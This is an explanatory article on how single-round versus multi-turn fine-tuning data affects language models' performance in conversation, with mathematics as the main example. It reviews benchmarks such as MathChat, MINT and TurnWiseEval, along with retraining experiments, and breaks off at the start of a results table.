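# How the format of fine-tuning data determines whether language models generalise beyond single-round question answering

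## What single-round fine-tuning teaches and what conversation requires

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains a language model on example responses, which the model learns to reproduce one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In mathematics, most of these examples have been one question paired with one worked answer, with no conversation before or after. But in conversation, people ask the resulting models follow-up questions, object that a step is wrong, or paste in a pupil's solution and ask where it fails. Since 2023, researchers have tested how far the skill learned from isolated pairs carries over to such exchanges, and which changes to the training examples help. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

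### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model is first pretrained on a very large body of text to predict each token from the tokens before it. The probability it gives to a whole text is the product of the probabilities it gives to each token: p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂), and so on. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the negative log-likelihood, which is the sum of −log p over the tokens that actually came next. A token adds about 0.11 to this loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the model gave it 0.01.

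Pretraining gives a model broad knowledge, but the model does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a pretrained model that follows "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and Italy. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model replies that the capital is Paris.

SFT uses the same loss function as pretraining but different text. Developers first put every example through a chat template, a fixed pattern that uses special tokens to mark where each message begins and ends and its role. The usual roles are system (standing instructions), user and assistant. An older convention of labelling messages with ordinary words such as "human" and "assistant" was dropped because a model may confuse those labels with the same words in other contexts (*Qwen Technical Report*, 2023). The template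 turns a conversation of any length into a single string of tokens, so predicting the tenth reply is the same kind of task as predicting the first, with more preceding text.

The loss does not cover the whole string. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, use a formula equivalent to

L = −Σⱼ mⱼ log p(tⱼ | t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁)

where mⱼ is 1 if token tⱼ belongs to an assistant response and 0 otherwise. The user's words therefore shape the prediction, but the model incurs no penalty for failing to predict them. This masking is a convention and not a necessity. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, gave prompt tokens a small weight, between 0.01 and 0.5, and found that models trained on short responses then did better on multiple-choice and short-answer tests.

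### One problem in five formats

The training format, which is how a training example is arranged, determines what the model learns to predict and what it predicts from. For example, a baker fills 4 trays with 6 rolls each and sells 9 rolls. How many are left? This problem can be turned into five quite different training examples.

| Format | Context | Text the model learns to write |
|---|---|---|
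| Bare answer | The question | 15 |
| Answer with chain of thought | The question | 4 trays of 6 rolls make 24 rolls. 24 − 9 = 15. The answer is 15. |
| Answer plus reflection | The question | The worked answer, followed by: Reflection. The 9 sold rolls are one and a half trays, so two and a half trays remain, and 2.5 × 6 = 15. In general, t trays of n rolls with s sold leave tn − s. |
| Mistake plus correction | The question | 4 + 6 = 10 rolls. No, that adds trays to rolls: 4 trays of 6 make 24. 24 − 9 = 15. The answer is 15. |
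| Three-turn dialogue | All messages so far | The worked answer, 15. Then, when the user asks how many rolls there are after one more tray, 15 + 6 = 21. Then, when the user asks how many bags of 3 those rolls fill, 21 ÷ 3 = 7. |

When the training target is only the final answer, the model learns p(answer | question), and only a token or two contribute to the loss. Adding a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning written before the final answer, changes this to p(steps | question) × p(answer | question, steps). The number 15 now directly follows "24 − 9", which makes it far easier to predict. Work on mathematical fine-tuning usually treats the whole worked solution as the answer, so from here on "answer" in p(answer | question) will mean the whole solution.

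*Learn Beyond The Answer* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) introduced the reflective format, under the name reflective augmentation, or RefAug. The model learns p(answer, reflection | question), which factors into p(answer | question) × p(reflection | question, answer). The first factor is the same as in the plain format. The second trains the model to keep reasoning about a solution already in its context, which is closer to what a follow-up question requires, although no user asks one in the training example. In use, the software stops the output at the word "Reflection", so any benefit must come from the changed weights, not from extra reasoning while answering. If the reflection came before the answer, the model would learn p(reflection, answer | question), and the reflection would become a longer chain of thought.

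Correction data consists of examples that contain a mistake followed by its correction. If the loss covers every response token, the model also learns to make the mistake. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) raise this concern in *Physics of Language Models*, along with a second one, that if a mask excludes the wrong step from the loss, the example may teach no more than a correct solution would. In principle, though, the model still learns to produce the right step after a wrong one. The developer can also move the mistake into an earlier message, to which the user objects. The model then learns the same correction, but from a context in which somebody has already pointed out that there is an error.

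The three-turn dialogue yields three predictions, the last of them p(answer 3 | question 1, answer 1, question 2, answer 2, question 3). Masking determines which of them count toward the loss. Lambert describes two common choices, loss on every assistant message or on the final one only, and notes that a developer can split a long conversation into several examples so that each reply is the target in one of them. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using both choices. The variant that answers directly is trained with loss on every assistant message, while the variant that reasons first is trained with loss on the final message only and up to five training samples per conversation. *MusaCoder* (2026), on a model that writes code for graphics processors, keeps failed attempts and error messages in the context but removes them from the loss, so that the model learns to respond to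 failures without learning to imitate them. *One-Pass to Reason* (2025) notes that a reasoning model's chain of thought is commonly removed from the context after each reply, so later turns build on the earlier answers without the reasoning behind them. Saying that a model was "trained on conversations" therefore does not specify which replies counted toward the loss or what stayed in the context.

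### Why mathematics settled on question-answer pairs

In 2023 and 2024, most mathematical fine-tuning data paired a single question with a worked answer, mainly because such pairs were easy to multiply and check. The two standard sources were small. GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, has 7,473 training questions, and MATH, a set of competition problems, has 7,500. In *MetaMath*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrite these questions (question augmentation) and write new solutions to them (answer augmentation). They kept only solutions whose final answer matched the known one, and ended with 395,000 pairs. *Common 7B Language Models Already Possess Strong Math Capabilities* (2024) used 960,000 synthetic examples in the style of GSM8K and 480,000 in the style of MATH. According to *NaturalReasoning* (2025), OpenMathInstruct-2 reached 14 million examples, using a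 majority vote on the final answer.

Single-round fine-tuning worked well on tests that had the same format as the training data. *MathChat* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best accuracy on GSM8K rose within a few years from 10.4%, for a model with 175 billion parameters, to 88.2%, for one with 7 billion. Conversations are harder to turn into training data because somebody has to write or simulate the user's next message, and a script can't filter the replies by checking a final number when the task is, for example, to explain a pupil's error.

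General-purpose data was also mostly single-round, though less uniformly. Of the twelve instruction sets that Wang and colleagues compared in 2023, nine averaged 1.0 rounds per example. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) examined two open sets and found that 95.5% of the examples in Tulu, which is widely used, were single-round, while most of those in SmolTalk were multi-round. In March 2026, *TurnWise* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues) still described open training recipes as primarily single-round.

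### What a conversation adds

In a multi-turn conversation, the model must take earlier messages into account when it responds, including its own. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) expresses this as a distribution over the response rₜ given the history q₁, r₁, q₂, r₂, …, qₜ. Single-round question answering is the special case in which the history contains only one question.

The first consequence is that the model's earlier answers become inputs to later rounds, and some of them are wrong. Suppose the model adds trays to rolls in the first round and reports that 10 − 9 = 1 roll is left. Asked about one more tray, it can carry the 1 forward and answer 7, and in the third round it will try to put seven rolls into bags of three. Or it can go back to the original question, notice the mistake and correct it. No example in a training set of correct, isolated pairs requires this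 kind of correction, because none contains an earlier answer. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, found that models rely too heavily on their earlier wrong attempts when a user reveals a task piece by piece.

Training on dialogues narrows this gap but may not close it. The earlier assistant messages in SFT come from the dataset and are usually correct, whereas in use the model writes them and they may contain its mistakes.

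Instructions also change during a conversation. In *A Survey on Multi-Turn Interaction Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) list patterns such as adding a constraint halfway through, refining the original request, or asking for a consistent role throughout. In mathematics, the sharpest change is from solving a problem to diagnosing an error. A teacher who pastes in "4 + 6 = 10, and 10 − 9 = 1" and asks what went wrong wants to know that the pupil added where multiplication was needed. A model fine-tuned only on problems followed by their solutions strongly tends to write out the solution instead.

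How much of this a test measures depends on its design. Li and colleagues distinguish static evaluation, where the transcript is fixed in advance, from interactive evaluation, where the next message depends on what the model wrote. The MathChat benchmark falls partly between the two, because its follow-up questions are fixed but the conversation history includes the model's own answers. MINT is interactive, since another model comments on each attempt.

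Reinforcement learning (RL), the main alternative to SFT, trains a model on responses it writes itself. A program or a second model assigns each response a number called the reward, and an update makes highly rewarded responses more probable. The aim is to maximise the expected reward, usually minus a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. In mathematics, the reward can be as simple as 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The model's own mistakes enter the training, which happens in SFT only if somebody includes them in the data. However, RL does not inherently involve conversation. In the standard set-up that Lambert describes for training on human preferences, each episode consists of one prompt and one completion.

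### Three meanings of transfer

Out-of-format generalisation means performing well on an arrangement of turns or instructions that the fine-tuning data did not contain. Studies of it tend to conflate three questions: whether accuracy in conversation rises in absolute terms, whether accuracy falls less between the first round and later ones, and whether the model still does what the user asks.

The later-round ratio measures the relative loss of accuracy by dividing accuracy in a later round by accuracy in the first. It can move in the opposite direction from absolute accuracy. For example, a model might answer 40% of first-round questions and 30% of third-round questions correctly, a ratio of 0.75. After fine-tuning on single question-answer pairs, it might answer 80% and 48% correctly, a ratio of 0.60. A user with a third question is better off with the fine-tuned model, even though its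 accuracy rose less than half as much in the third round as in the first. Somebody who looked only at the ratio would report that fine-tuning had damaged the model's conversational ability.

The ratio of third-round to first-round accuracy can also fall below 1 because later questions are harder, so a low value does not by itself show that a model has trouble with conversation. Comparing models on the same questions is more useful. The ratio also depends on whether later answers build on earlier ones. If each step succeeded independently with probability s, and the third answer required all three steps to be right, third-round accuracy would be s³ and the ratio s². Better arithmetic alone would then raise the ratio, even if the model handled dialogue no differently.

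The same divergence appears in real systems, outside mathematics. Graf and colleagues had a judge model compare replies given at the end of a conversation with replies to the same request on its own. Olmo 3.1 32B won 52.4% of comparisons against a fixed set of single-turn answers from GPT-4, and the smaller Olmo 3 7B won 36.8%. The larger model won only 34.0% against its own single-turn answers, and the smaller one won 38.9%. So the larger model gave better replies in conversation, but they fell further below its own single-turn answers.

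Checking only the final number in a reply doesn't show whether the model followed the instruction. If a teacher asks for a diagnosis of a pupil's error and the model replies "24 − 9 = 15, the answer is 15", a script that extracts the last number will mark the reply correct, even though it doesn't explain the error. Liang and colleagues use such a script for tasks that ask the model to solve a problem or correct a mistake. For error analysis and writing new problems, they have GPT-4 grade the replies from 1 to 5, with a separate grade for following the instruction.

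## Tests of finished models in conversation

The quickest way to find out whether single-round skill carries over to conversation is to test existing models in one. MathChat (2024) does this for mathematics. Liang and colleagues had GPT-4 expand each of the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K into items for four tasks, so all four use the same grade-school arithmetic.

### MathChat's four tasks

In the three-round follow-up task, the model answers the original GSM8K question and then two further questions that GPT-4 wrote about the same situation. GPT-4 and Claude checked the reference answers, and people wrote replacements for the 7.6% of items that failed the check.

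For error correction, GPT-4 wrote a deliberately wrong solution. The conversation presents it as the assistant's answer, and the user replies that it is wrong. In error analysis, the user submits the wrong solution, and the model must notice the error, explain it and fix it. In problem generation, the model receives a solved problem and must write a new one with its solution.

Only the final number counts in the follow-up and error-correction tasks. GPT-4 grades the two open-ended tasks, where an instruction-following score between 1 and 2 out of 5 means the tested model failed to understand what the user wanted.

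The table gives accuracy in per cent for three general-purpose models and five mathematical ones, all with about 7 billion parameters, and for three OpenAI models. It also gives the square of each first-round score, which Liang and colleagues compare with second-round accuracy.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 1 squared | Round 2 | Round 3 | Error correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-chat | 15.1 | 2.3 | 11.7 | 8.1 | 38.8 |
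| Mistral-Instruct | 32.1 | 10.3 | 20.4 | 13.7 | 51.2 |
| Gemma-it | 37.6 | 14.1 | 17.7 | 10.6 | 46.2 |
| MAmmoTH | 66.9 | 44.7 | 32.2 | 19.3 | 54.2 |
| MetaMath | 77.2 | 59.6 | 44.0 | 32.2 | 56.3 |
| WizardMath | 83.2 | 69.2 | 44.8 | 36.9 | 68.2 |
| DeepSeek-Math | 79.4 | 63.0 | 48.2 | 35.7 | 74.3 |
| InternLM2-Math | 83.8 | 70.2 | 40.2 | 28.6 | 72.7 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 74.7 | 55.8 | 55.3 | 45.6 | 75.9 |
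| GPT-4-turbo | 94.6 | 89.5 | 76.4 | 73.4 | 81.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.7 | 91.5 | 77.7 | 73.0 | 83.1 |

Mathematical training still helped in the later rounds. Even MAmmoTH, the weakest of the mathematical models, answered 19.3% of third-round questions correctly, against 13.7% for Mistral-Instruct, the best of the small general models. But the mathematical models lost far more accuracy over the rounds than GPT-3.5-turbo, which started 2.5 points behind MetaMath and finished 13.4 points ahead of it.

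On the open-ended tasks, the mathematical models had more trouble following the request than doing the arithmetic. When the user asked for a new problem, four of the five kept trying to solve the old one. WizardMath averaged 1.53 for following that instruction and DeepSeek-Math 1.95, while Mistral-Instruct averaged 4.44. In error analysis, the mathematical models often repeated the wrong solution or labelled it correct. InternLM2-Math did much better at writing problems, averaging 4.31, although it went through the same broad stages of mathematics-focused pretraining, SFT and preference tuning as DeepSeek-Math. Specialising in mathematics therefore does not by itself stop a model from following other instructions.

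Some of these failures could occur simply because the markers between turns are unfamiliar to a model trained on only one question-and-answer template. Liang and colleagues therefore ran the mathematical models in two ways, with the base model's chat template and with the whole conversation placed in the question part of the model's own template, and kept the better score for each task. The paper is inconsistent about whether this second method helped. Its introduction reports no significant improvement, while its section on prompting reports a significant improvement on follow-up questions and error correction, and almost none on the open-ended tasks. The published scores already include any gain from the method, so unfamiliar markers can't explain the losses that remain. However, a "question" that contains two earlier questions and their worked answers is still unlike anything in a set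 of isolated pairs.

### The squared-accuracy argument

Liang and colleagues also claim that the mathematical models deteriorate more than errors carried over from the first round would explain. If each round succeeds with probability x and the second answer can be right only when the first is, second-round accuracy should be x². All five mathematical models fell below this level; MetaMath, for example, scored 44.0% against an expected 59.6%. Liang and colleagues report that the general-purpose models all scored above it, which would suggest a weakness in dialogue specific to specialised models.

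The scores don't support the second half of this claim. GPT-4-turbo fell 13.2 points short of its square and GPT-4o 13.9 points, about as much as MAmmoTH (12.5) and DeepSeek-Math (14.9). GPT-3.5-turbo fell short by half a point. Only the three small general models beat the square, and they are the only ones that solved fewer than 40% of the first-round problems. The eight that fell short all solved more than 66%, so the test largely separates low scorers from high scorers.

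For a model with first-round accuracy x, second-round accuracy exceeds x² exactly when the ratio of second-round to first-round accuracy exceeds x, so models with higher first-round accuracy need a higher ratio to pass. LLaMA2-chat needed a ratio above 15% and reached 77%. GPT-4o failed because it needed a ratio above 96% and reached 81%, although that was the highest ratio of any model in the table.

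The square of first-round accuracy, x², is also a poor prediction for weak models, because some problems are harder than others. Suppose a model solves problem i with probability pᵢ, and each follow-up is exactly as hard as the original. Expected second-round accuracy is then the average of pᵢ², which equals x² plus the variance of pᵢ. It ranges from x², if all problems are equally hard for the model, to x, if the model always solves some problems and never solves the others. For LLaMA2-chat this range is 2.3% to 15.1%, and its actual score of 11.7% falls well within it. For GPT-4o the range is only 91.5% to 95.7%, so follow-up questions slightly harder than the originals would be enough to push its score below the square.

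A wrong first answer may not always spoil the later ones. In the example Liang and colleagues print, about the fabric needed for a robe, the second question changes a quantity in the original problem and the third restates the numbers needed to answer it, so a model could get both right after getting the first one wrong.

The ratio of later-round to first-round accuracy is a fairer measure here, and it differs little between the two groups of small models. In the third round, the general models kept between 28% and 54% of their first-round accuracy, and the mathematical models kept between 29% and 45%. GPT-3.5-turbo kept 61%. The evidence that the mathematical models are especially weak in later rounds therefore comes mostly from comparing them with GPT-3.5-turbo, which matches them in the first round but has a different developer, base model and training data.

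### Correcting a supplied mistake

WizardMath solved 83.2% of the problems when they were first presented, but only 68.2% after a wrong solution and a complaint from the user. MetaMath dropped by 21 points. The small general models improved, with LLaMA2-chat rising from 15.1% to 38.8%. Liang and colleagues think this suggests that over-tuning on single-round data leaves a model poor at learning from errors. Again, though, the strongest general models got worse, as the specialised ones did. GPT-4-turbo lost 13.5 points and GPT-4o lost 12.6, while the specialised DeepSeek-Math lost only 5.1.

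The wrong solutions themselves may have helped the weak models. GPT-4 classified 500 of the errors and attributed 41.8% to calculation, and a calculation error can leave the rest of the method intact. A model that could not have set up the problem alone may still be able to copy the set-up and redo the calculation. A strong model gains nothing from the set-up and can only be misled by the mistake.

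A model can also pass without correcting anything. The user has already said that the answer is wrong, and only the final number counts, so the model can ignore the earlier attempt and solve the problem afresh. Liang and colleagues saw this in models they had fine-tuned only on problem-solving data. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model can find a mistake. A low score is more informative. WizardMath could have scored about 83% by ignoring the wrong solution, but something in the conversation lowered its score by 15 points. Error analysis tests diagnosis more directly. WizardMath averaged 1.81 out of 5 for identifying the error, and GPT-3.5-turbo averaged 3.64.

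### Five turns with tools and feedback

The MathChat results include no base models, so they can't show how a model handled conversation before instruction tuning. The MINT results can, at least roughly, because Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested 20 models, including seven pairs of a base model and its tuned version.

The test set has 586 items, drawn from 29,307 in eight datasets after removing those that GPT-3.5-turbo could finish within two turns. About a third are mathematical, and the rest involve programming, general knowledge, questions that draw on several facts, and tasks in a simulated household. On each turn, the model can either run Python code or propose a solution, with at most five turns and two proposals. In one condition, the simulated user says only that a wrong answer is wrong, while in the other GPT-4 adds comments like those of a patient teacher.

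First-turn success was a poor guide to success after five turns. Claude 2 solved 26.4% of the tasks with one turn and Claude Instant 12.1%, but with five turns Claude Instant led by 45.9% to 39.9%. Rankings also changed among much newer systems in *UserSWE* (2026), a test of coding agents in conversation. Claude Fable 5.1 resolved the most tasks in the first turn, but GPT-6 Astra, which was last of the four leading agents through the third turn, was first by the eighth. The four finished within six points of each other, so the changes in rank were among agents of similar ability.

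Instruction tuning generally lowered success in MINT. With five turns and no feedback, CodeLLaMA 34B solved 28.2% of the tasks as a base model and 17.1% after supervised fine-tuning. LLaMA-2 70B fell from 26.4% to 17.9% after reinforcement learning on human preferences. When GPT-4 gave feedback, the gap between the base and tuned CodeLLaMA models widened from 11.1 to 15.4 points.

Three tuned models were exceptions. CodeLLaMA 7B improved from 4.3% to 8.7% and Lemur 70B from 26.3% to 37.0%, while Vicuna 7B scored 12.6% against 9.7% for its base, LLaMA-2 7B. Wang and colleagues suggest that Lemur and Vicuna benefited from ShareGPT, a collection of multi-turn conversations between people and ChatGPT, which would fit the idea that conversational data preserves conversational skill. However, Vicuna 13B was also fine-tuned on ShareGPT and scored 8.4% against 14.5% for its base.

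Formatting faults make the results harder to interpret. At least 15% of the ShareGPT examples contained a stray backslash before an underscore, which the Vicuna models reproduced, and their code failed to run. CodeLLaMA-Instruct 34B wrapped its programs in the wrong tag on every code-generation task, probably because its fine-tuning data used that tag. These faults are drawbacks of SFT that users would notice, but they are different from losing the ability to respond to earlier messages.

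The effect of tuning also differed greatly between kinds of task, which the overall averages do not show. On the reasoning tasks, which include the mathematics, five of the seven tuned models beat their own bases when there was no feedback. One of those five bases, CodeLLaMA 7B, scored zero, and the scoring program could not read some of its output. LLaMA-2 13B improved from 3.5% to 19.6% on reasoning after RL. Its overall score fell only because its success rate in the simulated household dropped from 50.0% to 3.7% and its programming score fell by a smaller amount.

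On the reasoning tasks, however, which are the part of MINT closest to mathematics, tuning usually raised absolute success but reduced the benefit of feedback. Six of the seven tuned models gained less from GPT-4's comments than their base models did. For Lemur 70B, the comments added 4.8 points before tuning and 0.9 after. Some of this reduction may be a selection effect, because the problems that a better model leaves unsolved are harder.

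### One problem in five messages

In both MathChat and MINT, the first message contains a complete task, but people often begin with less. Laban and colleagues took instructions from existing benchmarks and split each into pieces, which a simulated user reveals at most one per message. In one example, a GSM8K problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes and wants 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and gives the rate, the target and the melting in later messages.

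As a control, the model also receives the same pieces as a bulleted list in a single message. If a model does well with the list but badly in conversation, the cause can't be information lost in the splitting. On the GSM8K problems, the 15 models averaged 87.1% with the original wording, 86.2% with the list and 60.4% in conversation. GPT-4.1 fell from 91.7% with the original wording to 70.7% in conversation, and Llama 3.1 8B from 63.9% to 37.4%. Across all six tasks, which include programming and summarising, the average loss was 39%. These losses occurred even though the scoring favours the conversation, where the model may answer after every message and receives credit for its best attempt.

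Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times to see whether models became less able or less consistent. They define aptitude as the 90th percentile of a model's scores on an instruction, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Going from one message to several lowered aptitude by 16% on average and raised unreliability by 112%, so the same model could solve a problem in one run and fail on it in the next. Models relied too heavily on their early answers, which often contained guesses about facts the user had not yet revealed.

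Several plausible remedies had little effect. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 deteriorated about as much as the others. Warning the model that the user might reveal the task bit by bit raised accuracy by about one point. When randomness was removed from the model's choice of words, good and bad runs still differed by about 30 points. Restating every piece of the task in a final message helped more, but accuracy stayed below the single-message level.

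Newer models lose somewhat less. Laban's team has since retested the six tasks on models from GPT-5 onward and found a loss of 33% instead of 39%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. Not every model struggles to collect information over several turns. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) used mathematical problems with missing facts, which the model had to request either all at once or during a conversation. GPT-5-mini did equally well both ways and Gemini 3 Flash changed only slightly, while two Qwen3 reasoning models lost accuracy on the more complex problems.

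Researchers still disagree about the cause of the loss. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, argue that it comes from models' behaviour rather than a lack of skill, since the same model succeeds when it receives all the facts together. They reproduced the loss in five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, then trained each model to wait for missing facts and to give the same answers in conversation as it gave when the whole problem came in a single message. The training closed 75% to 100% of the gap on GSM8K problems, although no stronger model supplied the final answers. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the loss to a mismatch between what users express and what models understand, and proposes using a second model to rewrite the user's messages as explicit instructions.

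On either reading, the drop in performance has less to do with arithmetic than with judging what the user wants and when there is enough information to answer. Training on single-round pairs is an obvious possible cause, because in every such pair the model is supposed to answer immediately. But Laban and colleagues did not compare models trained with and without such pairs, so their results can't confirm this.

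### The same request with and without a history

TurnWiseEval removes the problem of missing facts because the final request in each conversation makes complete sense alone. Graf and colleagues took these requests from AlpacaEval, a single-turn test of general chat, and put related exchanges before them, for a total of up to eight user messages. GPT-4 wrote the assistant's earlier replies, so every model receives the same history rather than one containing its own mistakes.

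GPT-4.1 judged the comparisons. The first two columns of the table below give each model's win rate, in percent, against GPT-4's single-turn answers, with and without the conversation. The last column gives the win rate of each model's conversational replies against its own single-turn replies, so 50 would mean no difference.

| Model | Against GPT-4, in conversation | Against GPT-4, request alone | Against itself |
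|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 82.1 | 83.5 | 47.6 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 83.5 | 88.5 | 40.2 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 67.7 | 69.6 | 48.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 48.9 | 49.7 | 53.2 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 52.4 | 60.1 | 34.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 36.8 | 42.2 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.7 | 16.3 | 40.2 |

Of the ten models tested, only Qwen 3 8B won more than half of the comparisons with itself. GPT-5.2 and Qwen 3 32B won nearly half. GPT-5 Chat had the best scores against GPT-4, but did about as badly against itself as the far weaker Llama 3.1 8B. General ability and steadiness in conversation are therefore at least partly separate. Graf and colleagues link the Olmo models' poor results to the scarcity of multi-turn data in open training recipes. That is plausible, but Llama and GPT-5 Chat also won well under half of their comparisons, and their training differs in many other ways.

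The two kinds of comparison sometimes give conflicting results. Llama 3.1 8B did slightly better against GPT-4 in conversation than with the request alone, yet its answers in conversation won only 40.2% of comparisons with its own answers to the request alone. Length may explain the difference, because the scores against GPT-4 include a correction for it and the scores from the self-comparison do not. A judge that favours long answers would therefore penalise a model in the self-comparison for being briefer in conversation.

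### Too many differences at once

Comparing a model's single-turn and multi-turn scores can mislead if the tasks differ. In *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how models support people in crisis, the average score was 0.742 on single-turn tasks and 0.685 on multi-turn tasks. Its developers do not attribute this gap to the number of turns, because the multi-turn tasks may be harder and may be marked more strictly. They also tried to measure deterioration turn by turn, but withdrew that measure because clinicians who agreed fairly well about the final replies agreed barely more than chance about individual turns.

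MathChat has the same weakness, because GPT-4 wrote the later questions to require deeper understanding than the first. Laban et al. and Graf et al. avoid it by keeping the task fixed. Their experiments are good evidence that spreading a task over several messages, or putting other exchanges before it, can itself make replies worse.

Neither design can identify which part of a model's training is responsible, and MathChat cannot either. MetaMath was trained on rewritten GSM8K and MATH pairs. WizardMath went through RL as well as SFT, and DeepSeek-Math and InternLM2-Math also had mathematical pretraining and preference tuning. If these models share a weakness, single-round SFT is only one of several possible causes.

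MathChat comes closest to a controlled comparison with MetaMath and Mistral-Instruct, which both start from Mistral 7B. MetaMath answered 32.2% of third-round questions correctly, more than twice Mistral-Instruct's 13.7%. Relative to their first-round accuracy, the two models kept almost the same share, 42% for MetaMath and 43% for Mistral-Instruct. In error analysis, MetaMath received a lower grade for following the instruction, 2.51 against 3.50. On this evidence, single-round mathematical training made the model more accurate in conversation but worse at doing what the user asked, and barely changed the proportion of accuracy it lost by the third round.

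But MAmmoTH, which also starts from Mistral 7B and was trained on a different collection of mathematical problems, kept only 29%. Mistral-Instruct also had its own instruction tuning, so it differs from MetaMath in more than the absence of mathematical data. Isolating the effect of conversational data requires fine-tuning the same base model with and without it, as Liang and colleagues and Graf and colleagues later did.

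## Retraining one model with and without conversations

In a retraining experiment, researchers fine-tune one copy of a model on question-answer pairs and another on the same pairs plus some conversations, then give both the same test. The copies have the same pretraining, size and developer, so a gap between their scores comes either from the added data or from chance in the training runs.

Adding conversations to the training data adds turns, but also more text, new topics, other kinds of request and the writing style of whoever wrote the replies. If the model then answers follow-up questions better, it may have learned to use the conversation history, or it may only have seen more varied requests. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need to train a third copy of the model on the same conversations, each cut down to one exchange. Graf and colleagues trained such a copy in 2026,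 but the earlier experiments did not include one.

### Thirty conversations among a thousand answers

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA, a pretrained model with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 prompts with one carefully chosen response each. Most of these examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote others themselves. None of the examples was a conversation. The researchers then held ten live conversations with the resulting model, LIMA, and labelled each reply as fail, pass or excellent. LIMA could converse to some extent and referred back to earlier messages, but in six of the ten conversations it failed to follow a request within three exchanges.

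Zhou and colleagues then collected 30 conversations, ten of their own and twenty adapted from Stack Exchange comment threads, and fine-tuned the pretrained LLaMA again on all 1,030 examples. In ten new conversations based on the same prompts, the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. Seven of the ten conversations were significantly better overall than before, and three were about equal.

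One pair of transcripts illustrates the change. The user asks the model where it would go if it had invented a time machine, then asks it to turn the answer into a fictional essay. The version without dialogue training repeats most of its first answer, including the opening sentence, and adds a paragraph on why it can't travel far. The version with dialogue training writes a story set in ancient Egypt.

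Ten conversations is a small sample, and replies within one conversation are not independent. The conversations were live, so the two versions received different messages after the opening. The researchers also graded their own model. Still, a fall in the failure rate from 36% to 2% is unlikely to be due to chance.

Zhou and colleagues read the result as support for the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which format to use with people. Thirty conversations could hardly teach a model to converse from nothing, so most of the ability must already have been there. Single-round fine-tuning had neither removed it nor fully brought it out. But 1,000 varied examples change a model far less than the hundreds of thousands of problems in a mathematical training set, so the experiment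 doesn't show whether thirty conversations could repair a heavily specialised model.

### Examples in the prompt instead of the weights

If conversation is largely a matter of format, a pretrained model might learn it from examples in its prompt, without fine-tuning. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* The test was MT-Bench, in which the user asks a question and then a follow-up, and GPT-4 grades each reply out of 10. They started with URIAL, an existing prompt that contains some rules and three single-turn examples of good answers.

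With Llama 3.1 8B, those three examples barely affected the second reply, which scored 5.31 with them and 5.17 with no prompt. When Zhao and colleagues added a second exchange to each example, the score rose to 6.44. It reached 6.71 when they kept the three single-turn examples and added three two-turn ones under a separate heading. Mistral 7B benefited less. Extending the three examples raised its second-turn score from 5.55 to 5.68, the same as with no prompt, though the best arrangement reached 6.31. Adding six two-turn examples instead of three brought no clear further gain on either model.

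Two-turn examples also make the prompt longer, but the extra length probably doesn't explain the improvement. When Zhao and colleagues lengthened the prompt with more single-turn examples, second-turn scores fell, eventually below those of the model with no examples. The researchers suggest that the model copies the style of the examples in the prompt and doesn't adapt to a longer conversation.

The same kind of data had the opposite effect in fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned both models on up to 4,000 examples from SkillMix, a single-round set whose prompts combine different skills. Second-round scores rose with the number of examples, and Mistral's almost reached that of its developer's instruction-tuned version. So fine-tuning on single-round data can also improve a model's second-round answers. However, SkillMix is much more varied than a collection of word problems, and variety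 matters in mathematics too.

### Adding instructions and dialogues to mathematical data

Liang and colleagues retrained Mistral and Gemma, each with about 7 billion parameters, on four data mixtures and tested them on the MathChat tasks. All the mixtures contain about 540,000 mathematical examples, mostly problems with solutions, from a compilation that includes MetaMath's data. The second mixture adds 53,000 general instructions with responses, almost all of them single exchanges. GPT-4 answered 52,000 of these, and the rest come from LIMA's training set. The third mixture adds 50,000 general conversations to the second.

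The fourth mixture combines the mathematical data with MathChat-sync, a new dataset of 147,478 conversations about mathematics. To make it, Liang and colleagues sampled question-answer pairs from the mathematical data and had OpenAI models write realistic conversations around them. GPT-4 wrote 16,132 of these and the cheaper GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the rest. This mixture leaves out the separate general instructions and conversations.

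The table gives accuracy in per cent for the three follow-up rounds and for error correction. The last two columns give GPT-4's grades, from 1 to 5, for how well the model follows a request for an error analysis or a new problem.

| Model and training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 2 ÷ round 1 | Error correction | Error analysis | New problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
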